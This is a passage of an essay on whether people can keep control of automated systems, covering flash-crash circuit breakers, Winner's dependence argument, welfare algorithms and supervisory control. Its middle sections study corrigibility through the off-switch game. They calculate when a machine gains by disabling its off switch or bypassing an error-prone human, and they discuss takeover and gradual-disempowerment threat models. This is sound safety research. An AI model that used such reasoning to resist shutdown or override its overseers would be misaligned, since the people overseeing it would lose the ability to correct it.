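This supports both points suggested by the car example. No trader could have worked out the cause of the fall in the 15 seconds when it was steepest, so human judgement at that point would have come too late. But the exchange's staff had programmed an automatic pause, and it took effect in time. They had done the noticing, understanding and deciding beforehand, by choosing what would trigger the pause and how long it would last.

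One episode cannot show how far the price would have fallen without the pause, but the timing suggests that the pause helped. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) concluded that it had "worked effectively" by giving electronic buy orders time to arrive. The pause lasted five seconds, which was long enough for other computers to respond but gave people hardly any time to think.

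The pause also did not correct the program that had helped start the trouble. The program kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., and it sold roughly 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts after the pause, while prices were rising. The pause protected the market without anyone having to find out what was wrong.

### What a pre-set stop cannot foresee

A second crisis then hit individual shares, and this time automatic pauses did some of the damage. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. When the systems paused, staff had to work out whether the prices were errors, whether the exchanges would later cancel their trades, and whether some catastrophe had happened that they had not yet heard about. Many firms withdrew from the market altogether. Some went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few securities, because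 volume had risen almost tenfold.

Each pause met the time condition for the firm that used it, but a firm can't easily plan for other firms' withdrawals as well as its own. When many firms stopped buying at once, sellers found no buyers. Some trades went through at a penny a share and others at $100,000, because the only remaining quotes were placeholders that nobody had expected to be used.

People did get a chance to intervene at their own pace, because trades can be undone. That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40 p.m. Where harm is reversible, *T* may stretch from seconds to hours. However, the CFTC and SEC staff found that uncertainty over which trades would be cancelled made firms less willing to trade.

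The market-wide circuit breakers, which were supposed to halt all share trading in a severe fall, did not operate that day. Under the rules that the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee described, a 10 percent drop in the Dow Jones index halted trading for an hour if it came before 2 p.m., for half an hour if it came between 2 and 2:30, and not at all after that. The worst of the crash came at 2:45, so a slightly deeper fall would still not have stopped the market.

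The committee also worried that the five-second pause might be too short for buyers to reappear if prices fell because of real bad news. The exchange could repeat the pause at lower and lower prices, but the committee feared "cascading limits" that left time only for other algorithms to respond. It recommended that regulators consider a further safeguard with a longer delay. Regulators had since introduced five-minute pauses for single shares whose price moved 10 percent within five minutes, but in several cases one mistaken trade had set off a pause when nothing else was wrong.

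A price trigger cannot distinguish a panic from a typing error or from news that makes shares worth less. Someone has to judge which of these has happened, and the pause only gives them time to do so.

The safeguards were tested again on 24 August 2015, after a worldwide sell-off linked to fears about the Chinese economy. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) records that the E-Mini had already fallen by its 5 percent limit before the stock market opened. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, safeguards then delayed the opening of nearly half the shares that exchange-traded funds held. Such a fund's price should follow the value of its holdings. With many of those holdings not trading, fund prices dropped sharply, which set off more halts. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* counts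 1,278 halts in 327 exchange-traded products and reports the SEC's finding that trading rules had worsened the volatility.

In this case stops were in place, but one set helped to trigger another. People can and do revise the settings after such surprises. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* now gives market-wide thresholds of 7, 13 and 20 percent, with ten-minute halts at the first two and closure for the day at the third. But these revisions are based on crises that people have already studied.

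### Can an intelligent machine be obedient?

Wiener's other argument would hold even for a slow machine. Slaveholders, he wrote, wanted a slave who was intelligent enough to help with their work but also subservient, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have directed his master. He expected the same of machines as they became more capable.

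The comparison relies on the Greek having his own reasons to resist, starting with the wish to be free, and machines may lack such reasons. Samuel's reply that a machine has no will is stronger here than against the time condition.

Later researchers restated Wiener's worry without assuming that the machine has a will. A machine will do worse at almost any goal once someone switches it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A capable machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee therefore has a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival. In Samuel's terms, disabling the switch would be a subsidiary intention derived from the programmer's own instruction.

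Researchers call a machine *corrigible* if it lets people switch it off or change it. How to build a machine that is both capable and corrigible is a modern version of Wiener's question about the slave.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed solving this by making the machine uncertain about its goal. In their model, the machine aims to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, or switch itself off, or tell the human what it proposes and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

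For example, suppose the proposed action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the human, and only the human knows which. Switching the machine off is worth 0.

| The machine's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If it is worth −6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Defer to a human who errs 40% of the time | 6 | −2.4 | 1.8 |

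Deferring to a human who never errs gives the best result, because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. The machine does not need to value obedience to leave the switch alone, since a human who uses the switch well helps it achieve its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action might be either good or bad.

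This works only if the human's choice carries information. If lightning might cut the power at random, the machine would learn nothing from the outage and would gain by protecting itself.

In the last row, a less reliable human errs 40 percent of the time, blocking four in ten good actions and allowing four in ten bad ones. Deferring is worth 1.8, slightly less than the 2 from acting at once, so the machine bypasses the switch. The two options are worth the same at an error rate of 37.5 percent.

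Bypassing the off switch is sometimes the right thing to do. The paper gives the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be unwise to let the toddler switch the car off. Later work by Milli and colleagues, summarised in *The Veto Variable* (2026), found that a machine with a good model of an imperfect human's preferences can serve that person better than one that follows every order literally. Wiener was therefore right that perfect service and perfect obedience are not always the same. But the game shows that a fairly intelligent machine could have good reason to accept being switched off, though his remark about slaves suggests otherwise.

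### Once the machine is certain

The machine's reason to defer shrinks as it becomes more confident. If it rates the action as more likely to be good, with the payoffs unchanged, it will tolerate fewer human errors:

| Machine's probability that the action is worth +10 | Act at once | Defer to a human who never errs | Human error rate at which the machine stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 37.5% |
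| 80% | 6.8 | 8 | 13% |
| 95% | 9.2 | 9.5 | 3% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | any error at all |

A machine that is 100 percent certain an action is good gains nothing from the human's judgement. It is indifferent to bypassing the off switch if the human never errs, but real people do err, and even occasional errors give it a reason to bypass the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formula for the case where the machine's estimate of the action's worth follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of deferring is

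Δ = *σ*² × E[*π*′] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*)

E[*π*′] measures how strongly the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its true worth, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is what the machine gains from good human judgement, and the second is what it would lose if the human chose at random. When the machine is certain, *σ*² is zero and only the second term remains.

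*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game so that chance determines the action's true worth, while the machine relies on its own estimate of that worth. A machine that is certain of its estimate will therefore bypass the switch just as readily when it is wrong as when it is right, even though people most need to stop it when it is wrong.

Designers can't solve this by making a machine as uncertain as possible. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty about what its user wanted. Adding more made it more likely to defer but less useful, and its usefulness fell more when it had many actions to choose from.

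The game also treats the human as the machine's only source of information. The authors pointed out that a machine with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the example, a machine that could discover the action's true value without losing any payoff would get an average payoff of 5 whatever the human's error rate, so it would do better without the human unless the human never erred.

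The problem gets worse when the machine knows things the human does not. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues showing that such a machine may resist shutdown even if its goals match the human's. This is a more convincing version of Wiener's argument about the Greek slave. As a machine comes to know more than its supervisor, it will estimate that more of the supervisor's decisions are mistakes, even if the supervisor is as careful as before.

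The original game also has no penalty for waiting, an assumption that links Wiener's two arguments. A machine that waits for permission gives people all the time they need, because it does no harm in the meantime. But if waiting lowers the payoff by *c*, deferring to a human who never errs yields 5 − *c*, which is better than acting at once only when *c* is less than 3. If an automatic brake paused to consult the driver in fog, the car would hit the wall. People often automate a task because delay is harmful, so deference may do the most harm where Wiener's time condition is hardest to meet.

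### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still uses the idea of uncertainty but no longer relies on it alone. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies people of limited rationality, who send the machine imperfect signals about their preferences. It proves that the machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, and warns against building AI systems on learning methods that ignore uncertainty. But uncertainty is not sufficient. In the first table above, the machine is as uncertain as it can be about whether the action is good or bad, and it still bypasses a human who errs 40 percent of the time.

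Another approach is to make the machine value a working off switch for its own sake. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes this approach and defines the switch as working if the machine actually ends up off whenever it waits for the human's decision and the human chooses "off".

Whether the machine defers depends on how much it values keeping the switch working. Suppose it is certain its action is worth 10, and the human would wrongly stop it 40 percent of the time. Disabling the switch and acting is then worth 10, and deferring is worth 6. A penalty of 5 for disabling the switch lowers the value of acting to 5, so the machine defers. But if the action were worth 100, acting would still be worth 95 after the penalty and deferring only 60, so no fixed penalty is large enough for every case.

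One way round this is to rank a working switch above everything else, so that no amount of other benefit can outweigh it. Mathematicians call utilities with this property non-Archimedean. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for them and for preferences that leave some outcomes unranked. A strict ranking solves the problem of large stakes, but it can cause harm when the human is wrong, as when the driverless car has to obey the toddler.

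In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) considers making shutdown an AI's main goal. An AI too weak to shut itself down would do best by pursuing the other task people give it. An AI strong enough to escape their control would use that strength to switch itself off, so the most dangerous systems would remove themselves. Conitzer calls the proposal unorthodox and warns that the AI might shut itself down by blowing up the world, or might first launch other powerful AI systems to make sure it stayed off.

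These results and proposals all concern idealised machines, and only observation can show how current AI agents behave when people try to stop them. In the models, whether a machine lets people stop it depends on how its designers set up its goals and its uncertainty. Designers may therefore be able to reduce the risk of Wiener's conflict between intelligence and obedience, though so far only by giving up some usefulness or speed.

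## Winner's argument that dependence removes the choice to stop

People may depend on a machine too much to turn it off, even if its off switch always works. Winner based much of his argument in *Autonomous Technology* on this kind of dependence. A few engineers can shut down a city's power supply in minutes, but the city would then lose its water pumps, traffic lights and refrigerators, so nobody will leave the power off for longer than a repair takes.

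Winner used the medical term "apraxia", the inability to make coordinated movements, to describe a whole system stopping or falling into chaos when one important link fails. He cited the 1965 blackout on the American East Coast. He argued that the threat of such breakdowns leads people to treat keeping the major systems running as a moral duty, and to regard tampering by non-experts as malicious. He concluded that people who rely for their existence on systems they neither understand nor control "are not at liberty to change those systems in any way whatsoever".

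Winner's claim that dependence removes the choice to stop is too strong. Suppose a faulty payment system does $2 million of harm a month, going without it would cost $50 million a month, and a replacement takes 24 months to build. Stopping at once would cost $1,200 million (24 × $50 million). Keeping the faulty system until the replacement is ready would cost $48 million (24 × $2 million), plus the price of the replacement. The owner can't sensibly stop today but can in two years. Winner therefore has to explain why people don't build the replacement, or why they stop wanting one.

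### The technological imperative

Winner's explanation rests partly on what he called the technological imperative. A technology works only if people rearrange its surroundings to suit it. A car is useless without roads, fuel, repair shops and factories, and each of these has requirements of its own. People who want a result and have chosen a means to it must also supply "the entire set of means to the means", much of which they may not have foreseen. Winner insisted that this involved no occult force.

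Electricity shows how dependence gradually removes the choice to stop. Once people use it to light their homes and do their work, planners see more power stations as a necessity, and anyone who objects sounds foolish or cruel. Money that might have paid for an alternative goes into extending the existing system, which makes still more people depend on it. Winner thought it hardly mattered who was in charge, because a revolutionary government that took over the grid would face the same demand as the capitalists it had overthrown and would take roughly the same steps.

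But a country that needs electricity still has many choices, including how to generate it. After the 1973 oil crisis, France and Denmark both had to secure their power supply, and France built dozens of nuclear reactors while Denmark built none.

Winner drew heavily on Jacques Ellul, the French sociologist who wrote *The Technological Society*. Ellul used "technique" for any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, from machine tools to advertising and public administration. He claimed that technique had become autonomous, limited by neither morals nor politics. In his view, people only appear to choose between methods. They compare results and adopt whatever is most efficient, which a machine could do, so a person is "a device for recording effects and results". This holds only if everyone agrees on what to measure. Someone who wants a power station to be cheap, safe and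 quiet still has to decide how much safety is worth how much money.

Ellul also expected the state to take control of all the separate techniques, because only the state could coordinate them. Winner thought instead that large corporations, utilities and public agencies would be strong enough to resist central control, and that they would steer the state more often than it steered them.

### Reverse adaptation

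Winner used the term "reverse adaptation" for people adjusting their ends to suit the means they already have. People usually suppose that they decide what they want first and then look for a tool. For example, American schools wanted to know how well their pupils were educated, and used multiple-choice tests that a computer could mark. Pupils then spent much of their time practising for the tests, and officials began to worry that the pupils could no longer write.

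Organisations do the same when they outlive their purpose. Winner's example is NASA, which had finished its main task by landing astronauts on the Moon. Its leaders then proposed a space shuttle, flights to Mars and colonies on asteroids. According to Winner, their basic argument each time was that the country must not let such a team fall apart. He wrote that large organisations also influence the regulators who are supposed to control them, create demand through advertising, or announce a threat or shortage that only they can deal with. He noted that power companies advertised electric luxuries while warning of an energy crisis.

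Managers cannot always save a large system by finding a new reason for it. American politicians refused much of what the aerospace industry wanted. NASA had to cancel its last planned Moon landings, and its share of federal spending fell from over 4 percent in the mid-1960s to about 1 percent a decade later. In 1971 Congress stopped paying for a supersonic airliner, which is another of Winner's examples. Winner said that reverse adaptation was not universal, but he predicted that it would become more important as large systems came to dominate more of life.

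### Complexity and the loss of agency

Winner also argued that people can lose the ability to direct a system because none of them understands enough of it. In his best example, Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the German army to mobilise on 1 August 1914 under the Schlieffen plan, which began with an attack in the west. Later that day he heard that Britain might keep France neutral, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to halt the westward advance. Moltke replied that it could not be done, because the arrangements had taken a year to make. A single army corps, one of forty, needed 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, and another 140 trains for its supplies, all running to a fixed timetable.

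The Kaiser had noticed the problem in time and had the authority to act, but he did not know enough about the railways to challenge Moltke. Winner took the story from the historian Barbara Tuchman and reports her evidence that the army could have halted the plan. The lesson differs from the one about power cuts, because here the plan went ahead when a halt merely seemed impossible to the one man who could order it. A second opinion from a railway officer might have been enough to change his mind.

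Computers make such second opinions harder to get, because they hide work that clerks used to do in the open. Winner cited the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's answer to Samuel, who had argued that a machine does only what people put into it. Minsky replied that a program may evolve in ways its programmer does not understand, so the programmer cannot claim full knowledge of what it will do or full responsibility for it. Winner worried about where that responsibility would go, because in a big enough organisation the people who carry out an order are too junior to blame and the people who gave it are too far away to have known what happened.

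The American social psychologist Donald Michael made a similar prediction about computers fifteen years earlier. In *Cybernation*, Michael (1962) coined the title word for automation and computers together. He thought competition would force firms and nations to adopt them, and he quoted Wiener's warning that designers and operators would no longer know how their machines reached conclusions. He expected a small, almost separate society of people who understood advanced computers, some of them trained from childhood. They would be unable to share what they knew with the average citizen, or even with many scholars. Like the Kaiser with Moltke, everyone else would have to take their word for what the machines could do.

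The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that governments work well by "muddling through", without anyone having to understand the whole. Each agency looks after the values it knows about, changes its policies in small steps and bargains with the others. Winner answered that this relies on something like Adam Smith's invisible hand, and he pointed to modern cities, where many sensible small decisions had added up to a mess. Lindblom's method suits correcting particular faults, but it helps less when people want to give a system a new purpose, because no agency is responsible for that.

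Winner's remedy was for people to find out what they depend on by doing without it for a while. He called this "epistemological Luddism", after the English textile workers who broke machines, although he did not advocate breaking anything. A group would agree in advance to disconnect a technology such as the car or the telephone, record what went wrong, and then decide whether to reconnect it. The proposal is hard to reconcile with his claim that dependent people cannot change their systems. It is also a sensible test of that claim, because a town that managed without cars for a month would learn that it depends on them less than it thought.

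### Choices that become hard to undo

Three years later, Winner turned from whole systems to particular objects. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), he argued that people can settle a political question by the way they build something. His most famous example comes from Robert Caro's biography of Robert Moses, who built roads and parks in New York. Moses gave some bridges over the Long Island parkways as little as nine feet of clearance, too low for twelve-foot buses. According to Caro, he did this to keep poor and black people, who travelled by bus, away from places such as Jones Beach. A later council would have to rebuild some two hundred bridges to undo this, which is much harder than repealing a discriminatory law.

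Winner's example of the low parkway bridges is weaker than it seems. Bernward Joerges argued in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) that the rules already kept buses off the parkways and that buses could reach the beach by other roads. If he is right, the low bridges did not keep bus passengers from the beach.

Winner had a better-documented case in the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed. It cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost by the late 1970s. Nobody had planned this, but anyone who later wanted small farms back would have had to recreate thousands of businesses, which is much harder than turning off the harvesters.

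Winner argued that some technologies leave hardly any room for choice. Any country with an atom bomb needs a strict chain of command to guard it, whatever its form of government. Nuclear power that ran on recycled plutonium might bring background checks and covert surveillance, because terrorists could steal the fuel. A government could easily switch off the reactors, but it could not give up the whole system, because it would still have to guard the plutonium for thousands of years.

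Winner distinguished such cases from those in which a technology merely fits well with a certain kind of politics, as supporters of solar power say it fits with local democracy. People often confuse the two, which helps managers. Workers who ask for a say in running a railway are told that this is "no way to run a railroad", although perhaps nobody has tried it.

Winner concluded that people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, before they have invested money and formed habits around it. David Collingridge (1980), in *The Social Control of Technology*, explained why they so rarely use that freedom. Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become part of the economy and changing it is slow and expensive. Philosophers of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge still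 thought control was possible, and he advised decision makers to assume that they would make mistakes and to prefer technologies that let them monitor effects and correct mistakes quickly and cheaply.

### Hughes's alternative: momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electric power networks, gave an account that fits everything Winner noticed about dependence without concluding that people are stuck. In the essay *Technological Momentum* (1994), Hughes argued that society shapes a young system more than the system shapes society, and that the balance shifts as the system grows. The factories, trained engineers, investors, customers and laws behind a mature system give it momentum, so it tends to keep going in the same direction and small efforts to redirect it make little difference.

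Enough pressures acting together can redirect a large technological system. Hughes's example is the American car industry, which for decades made large cars that used a lot of petrol. After the oil embargo of 1973, petrol prices rose and drivers bought small imported cars. Competition from these imports put pressure on manufacturers in Detroit, environmental campaigners helped win laws on pollution and fuel economy, and engineers found ways to meet them. None of these groups could have changed the industry alone.

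Hughes and Winner would both expect a lone reformer to fail. They differ on what happens when many people push for change together, and the history of the car industry supports Hughes. It also shows that a system can keep much of its momentum after it changes direction. Americans got more efficient cars but went on building their lives around driving, so they redirected the system without becoming much less dependent on it.

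### When institutions no longer need people

Winner argues that people lose the choice to stop because they need the system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes this loss to governments and businesses no longer needing people.

Winner had noticed that this kind of need is often one-sided. A household depends on the electricity company, but the company would scarcely notice the loss of one household. Taken together, though, customers and workers matter a great deal, and a strike or a boycott can force a company to change. Kulveit and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove even this collective power, roughly as follows:

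1. Firms need people as workers and customers. States need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gives leaders a reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content, whether or not they care about them.
2. AI systems become able to do most of this work better or more cheaply.
3. Firms and states that hold back lose ground to those that don't, so most of them replace people.
4. Institutions then have less reason to serve people. Citizens may still vote, but a government that taxes AI companies and relies on automated police has less to fear from ignoring them.
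5. Each loss makes the others worse. Businesses that no longer depend on human workers can use their wealth to change the law, for example.

All of this could happen without a sudden disaster or an AI system that seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could still be permanent.

Mumford's point was about soldiers and clerks who might refuse to obey. Kulveit and colleagues extend it to everyone whose work, taxes or spending an institution relies on, including people who never disobey. Michael had already written that automation appeals to managers partly because it means fewer union negotiations and fewer over-long coffee breaks.

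Competition is also a better reason than Mumford's to think that even rulers would lose control. A president or chief executive who insists on making decisions personally may fall behind rivals who let faster machines decide, so people at the top have to delegate more than they would like.

When the paper appeared, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that things would go this way if developers could make each AI system do what its user wants at little extra cost. People would then have capable assistants to warn them that they were losing influence and to help them keep it. He was more worried that a small group would use AI to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues hold that obedient AI systems are not enough, because a system that does what a company wants will also help it replace its staff and lobby for weaker laws. The disagreement is therefore about whether people with good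 advice could cooperate to stop a competition that harms nearly all of them.

Another difficulty is that states already support many people whose labour they do not need. Pensioners do well in most rich democracies, largely because they vote. Norway has remained a democracy even though enormous oil revenues since the 1970s have made its government less reliant on ordinary taxpayers. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to staff its offices and police its streets. These cases suggest that established rights can survive some loss of bargaining power, but we can't infer from them what would happen if people lost nearly all of it.

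### Robodebt

Two automated systems for checking welfare claims show what stopping such a system involves. Neither is a case of the strongest form of dependence, since the governments using them could keep paying benefits without them. If dependence were the main obstacle, both should have been easy to stop.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had received too much in benefits by comparing the income they had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only a figure for a longer period, often the whole year, so the scheme spread that figure evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13. The scheme would average her A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights and show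 her earning A$500 a fortnight while she was on benefits, when she had truthfully reported earning nothing. She would receive a bill unless she could prove otherwise.

This is an almost pure case of reverse adaptation. The law required officials to assess what people had earned each fortnight, but they had annual figures, so they assessed something different.

Ministers and senior officials could have ended the scheme on any day. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in its July 2023 report that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow debts to be calculated this way. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that a debt based on averaging had no legal basis. But the tribunal could only set aside the debts of people who appealed. The department kept sending bills and did not challenge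 his decision in a higher court, where a ruling would have been public and binding.

Legal aid lawyers in the state of Victoria finally forced the government to act. In 2019 they took up the case of a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, but the department reduced her debt to zero, which left the court with little to decide. They brought a second case for Deanna Amato. While that case was under way in September, the government's chief legal adviser told it that the method was unlawful. In November the government stopped relying on averaging alone, and the Federal Court declared Amato's debt invalid. That was more than four years after the scheme started and 32 months after Carney's ruling. The government later agreed to repay about A$720 million.

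Technical dependence explains very little of this delay. Staff had checked suspicious cases by hand before, and could have done so again. The government did depend on the scheme financially, because it had counted the expected savings in its budget. The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and also found that officials had concealed or avoided unwelcome legal advice. Winner's remarks about responsibility fit this case better than his remarks about power cuts. Many people knew part of what was wrong, and those with the authority to act could say that somebody else had checked. Correcting individual debts helped the scheme survive, because it kept the scheme's legality from being tested in court.

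### SyRI

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, had a legal basis from 2014. It combined data from many public bodies, such as work, benefits, tax and housing records, to identify people who seemed more likely to commit fraud. The government used it in a handful of mainly poor neighbourhoods and kept the risk model secret, so people flagged by SyRI had little chance of finding out, let alone objecting.

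Parliament could have repealed the SyRI law, the responsible minister could have stopped using the system, and cities could refuse to take part, as Rotterdam did when it withdrew in 2019. Everyone else had to go to court. A group of civil rights organisations, joined by a trade union and two well-known writers, sued the state in March 2018. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges objected that the system was too opaque for anyone to check whether it was accurate or discriminated. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. The ruling came 23 months after the suit began and about six years after the law came into force.

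The claimants did not need to understand how SyRI worked. The state refused to explain it, and this secrecy, which had protected the system from the people it flagged, helped the claimants defeat it in court. Outsiders can therefore have some power over a complex system, because a judge can require the people who run it to justify it and can stop it if they fail.

Australian law also let Robodebt's victims go to court. The Dutch case moved faster partly because the claimants attacked the whole law from the start, whereas Australians mostly appealed against their own debts. SyRI was also much smaller, and the government had less money at stake.

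The claimants stopped SyRI without changing what the government wanted such systems to do. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology to do it. Within months, the Dutch government had sent parliament a broader bill on sharing data between public bodies and private companies, which opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI".

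## The case that design, not automation, decides who keeps control

Robodebt lasted mainly because of officials' choices rather than its software. Many engineers and some historians of technology similarly argue that automation in general does not take control away from people by itself, and that the people who design and own a machine decide who can intervene in it. Their argument is strongest where a person doing the work by hand would have had almost no control anyway.

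### What delegation frees a person to do

An attendant who set the speed on Watt's governor and let it work the steam valve exercised a simple form of supervisory control. Under Sheridan's strict definition, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Supervisory control*, operators are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer" that runs its own control loop. The supervisor still has to plan, watch for faults, diagnose them, intervene when necessary and learn from what happened. *Supervisory Control Systems* (Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1983) lists chemical plants, ships, aircraft, city railways and patient monitoring among the uses of supervisory control, and notes that the work requires people to absorb a great deal of information quickly.

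In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave a general reason why people need this kind of help. Under his law of requisite variety, a regulator needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances. If it responds in the same way to two disturbances, it gets two different results, and at least one of them is wrong. Suppose a boiler can go wrong in twelve ways and its operator has three remedies. One of the remedies must serve for at least four faults, so at least four different results remain possible.

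Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law as a formula:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses, and V(E) is the variety left in the outcome. K is the amount of variety that buffering absorbs, as a large tank absorbs a brief surge. Variety is a logarithm, so a choice between two equally simple possibilities counts as one unit, and sixty such choices count as sixty units.

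A hypothetical plant has twenty tanks. The level in each tank drifts up or down every twenty seconds, and someone has to make the opposite adjustment, so the plant needs sixty corrections a minute. Its one operator goes round the tanks in a fixed order and can make one correction a minute. V(D) is 60 and V(R) is 1, so without buffering V(E) is at least 59. The operator fixes one drift in sixty and cannot hold even one tank steady, because each tank needs three corrections a minute.

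Now the owner fits each tank with a small controller that makes the three corrections itself. The operator can still do only one thing a minute, but can use that minute to change the level a controller maintains in its tank. One change governs all 180 corrections the controller makes over the next hour. In twenty minutes the operator could set new levels for all twenty tanks, whereas before automation nobody in this plant could choose the levels at all.

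The controllers also meet Wiener's time condition, since they act within seconds and leave the slower decisions to the person. But the operator is no faster than before, so if three controllers fail together, an operator who can make one correction a minute has to make nine. The law applies to the controllers as well. A controller that can only open or close a valve cannot respond to a cracked tank, so the operator has to supply the responses that the designer left out.

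The owner could also help this operator without automation, by buying tanks so large that each needed correcting only once every twenty minutes. The whole plant would then need one correction a minute, and one person could run it by hand. The owner would pay for more steel, and the plant would take longer to reach a new level.

### Shneiderman's two dimensions

The tank operator gained control as the plant became more automatic. Sheridan and Verplank's single scale cannot represent this. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, blamed such scales for persuading designers that every gain in automation must cost some human control. Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist, proposed measuring the two separately. His diagram has four quarters, and he placed everyday devices in each, including these:

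| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycle | Phone camera |
| **Low human control** | Mousetrap | Airbag |

A mousetrap is simple, but its owner doesn't control when it springs. A cyclist does nearly everything involved in riding, and usually wants to. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could decide whether it should, so people can control it only beforehand, through design and testing. A phone camera sets the aperture, focuses and compensates for shaking hands, but the photographer previews the picture and decides when to take it. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the photographer can tap on the person to correct the focus.

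Shneiderman describes four designs for one job, pain relief in hospital, which shows that a designer had a choice. The table does not show this, because its devices do different jobs. A simple drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine. A more automatic pump varies the dose by time of day and by readings from body sensors, although no sensor measures the pain a patient feels. A third design gives the patient a trigger to squeeze, and prevents overdoses by refusing further doses for six to ten minutes and capping the total over a few hours. The fourth keeps the trigger but uses sensors and machine learning to choose the dose, and a hospital control centre monitors hundreds of pumps.

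Shneiderman favoured the fourth design and rated it high in both automation and human control. But patients using the third pump decide how much morphine to take, within limits, while those using the fourth can only ask for more, and the machine sets the amount. The fourth design therefore gives hospital staff more control and the patient less. A single axis for "human control" obscures this difference because it combines different people and different acts. Shneiderman acknowledged that researchers still needed objective measures of both control and automation.

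Shneiderman did not want designers to maximise either automation or human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) calls these mistakes over-automation and over-control. His example of over-automation is MCAS, the automatic system on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down. It relied on a single sensor, and Boeing neither described it in the pilots' manual nor trained pilots to override it. His examples of avoiding too much human control include a lock that prevents pilots from engaging a jet's reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground.

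*Human-controllable AI* (2025) applies the scheme to trading algorithms and warns that fully autonomous ones could destabilise a market before any trader can react. The crash of May 2010 supports this warning. It also supports Shneiderman's point about design, because the company whose selling program helped start the crash had previously made a similar sale far more slowly, using programs that took account of price.

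### Three Mile Island

The lock on reverse thrust exists because a person who intervenes can make things worse, as operators did at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape.

Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* describes the first minutes of the accident. The emergency water lines to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, were blocked, so the generators boiled dry after about a minute and 45 seconds. The reactor's coolant heated up and expanded, which helped raise the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the coolant under pressure. At two minutes the pressure dropped sharply, and two emergency pumps started automatically, adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute.

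The operators were used to judging the amount of water by the level in the pressurizer. That level was still rising, so they thought the reactor had plenty. Within a few minutes they turned off one emergency cooling pump and cut the other to a small fraction of its flow. In fact the reactor was losing water, and about half of its core eventually melted. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

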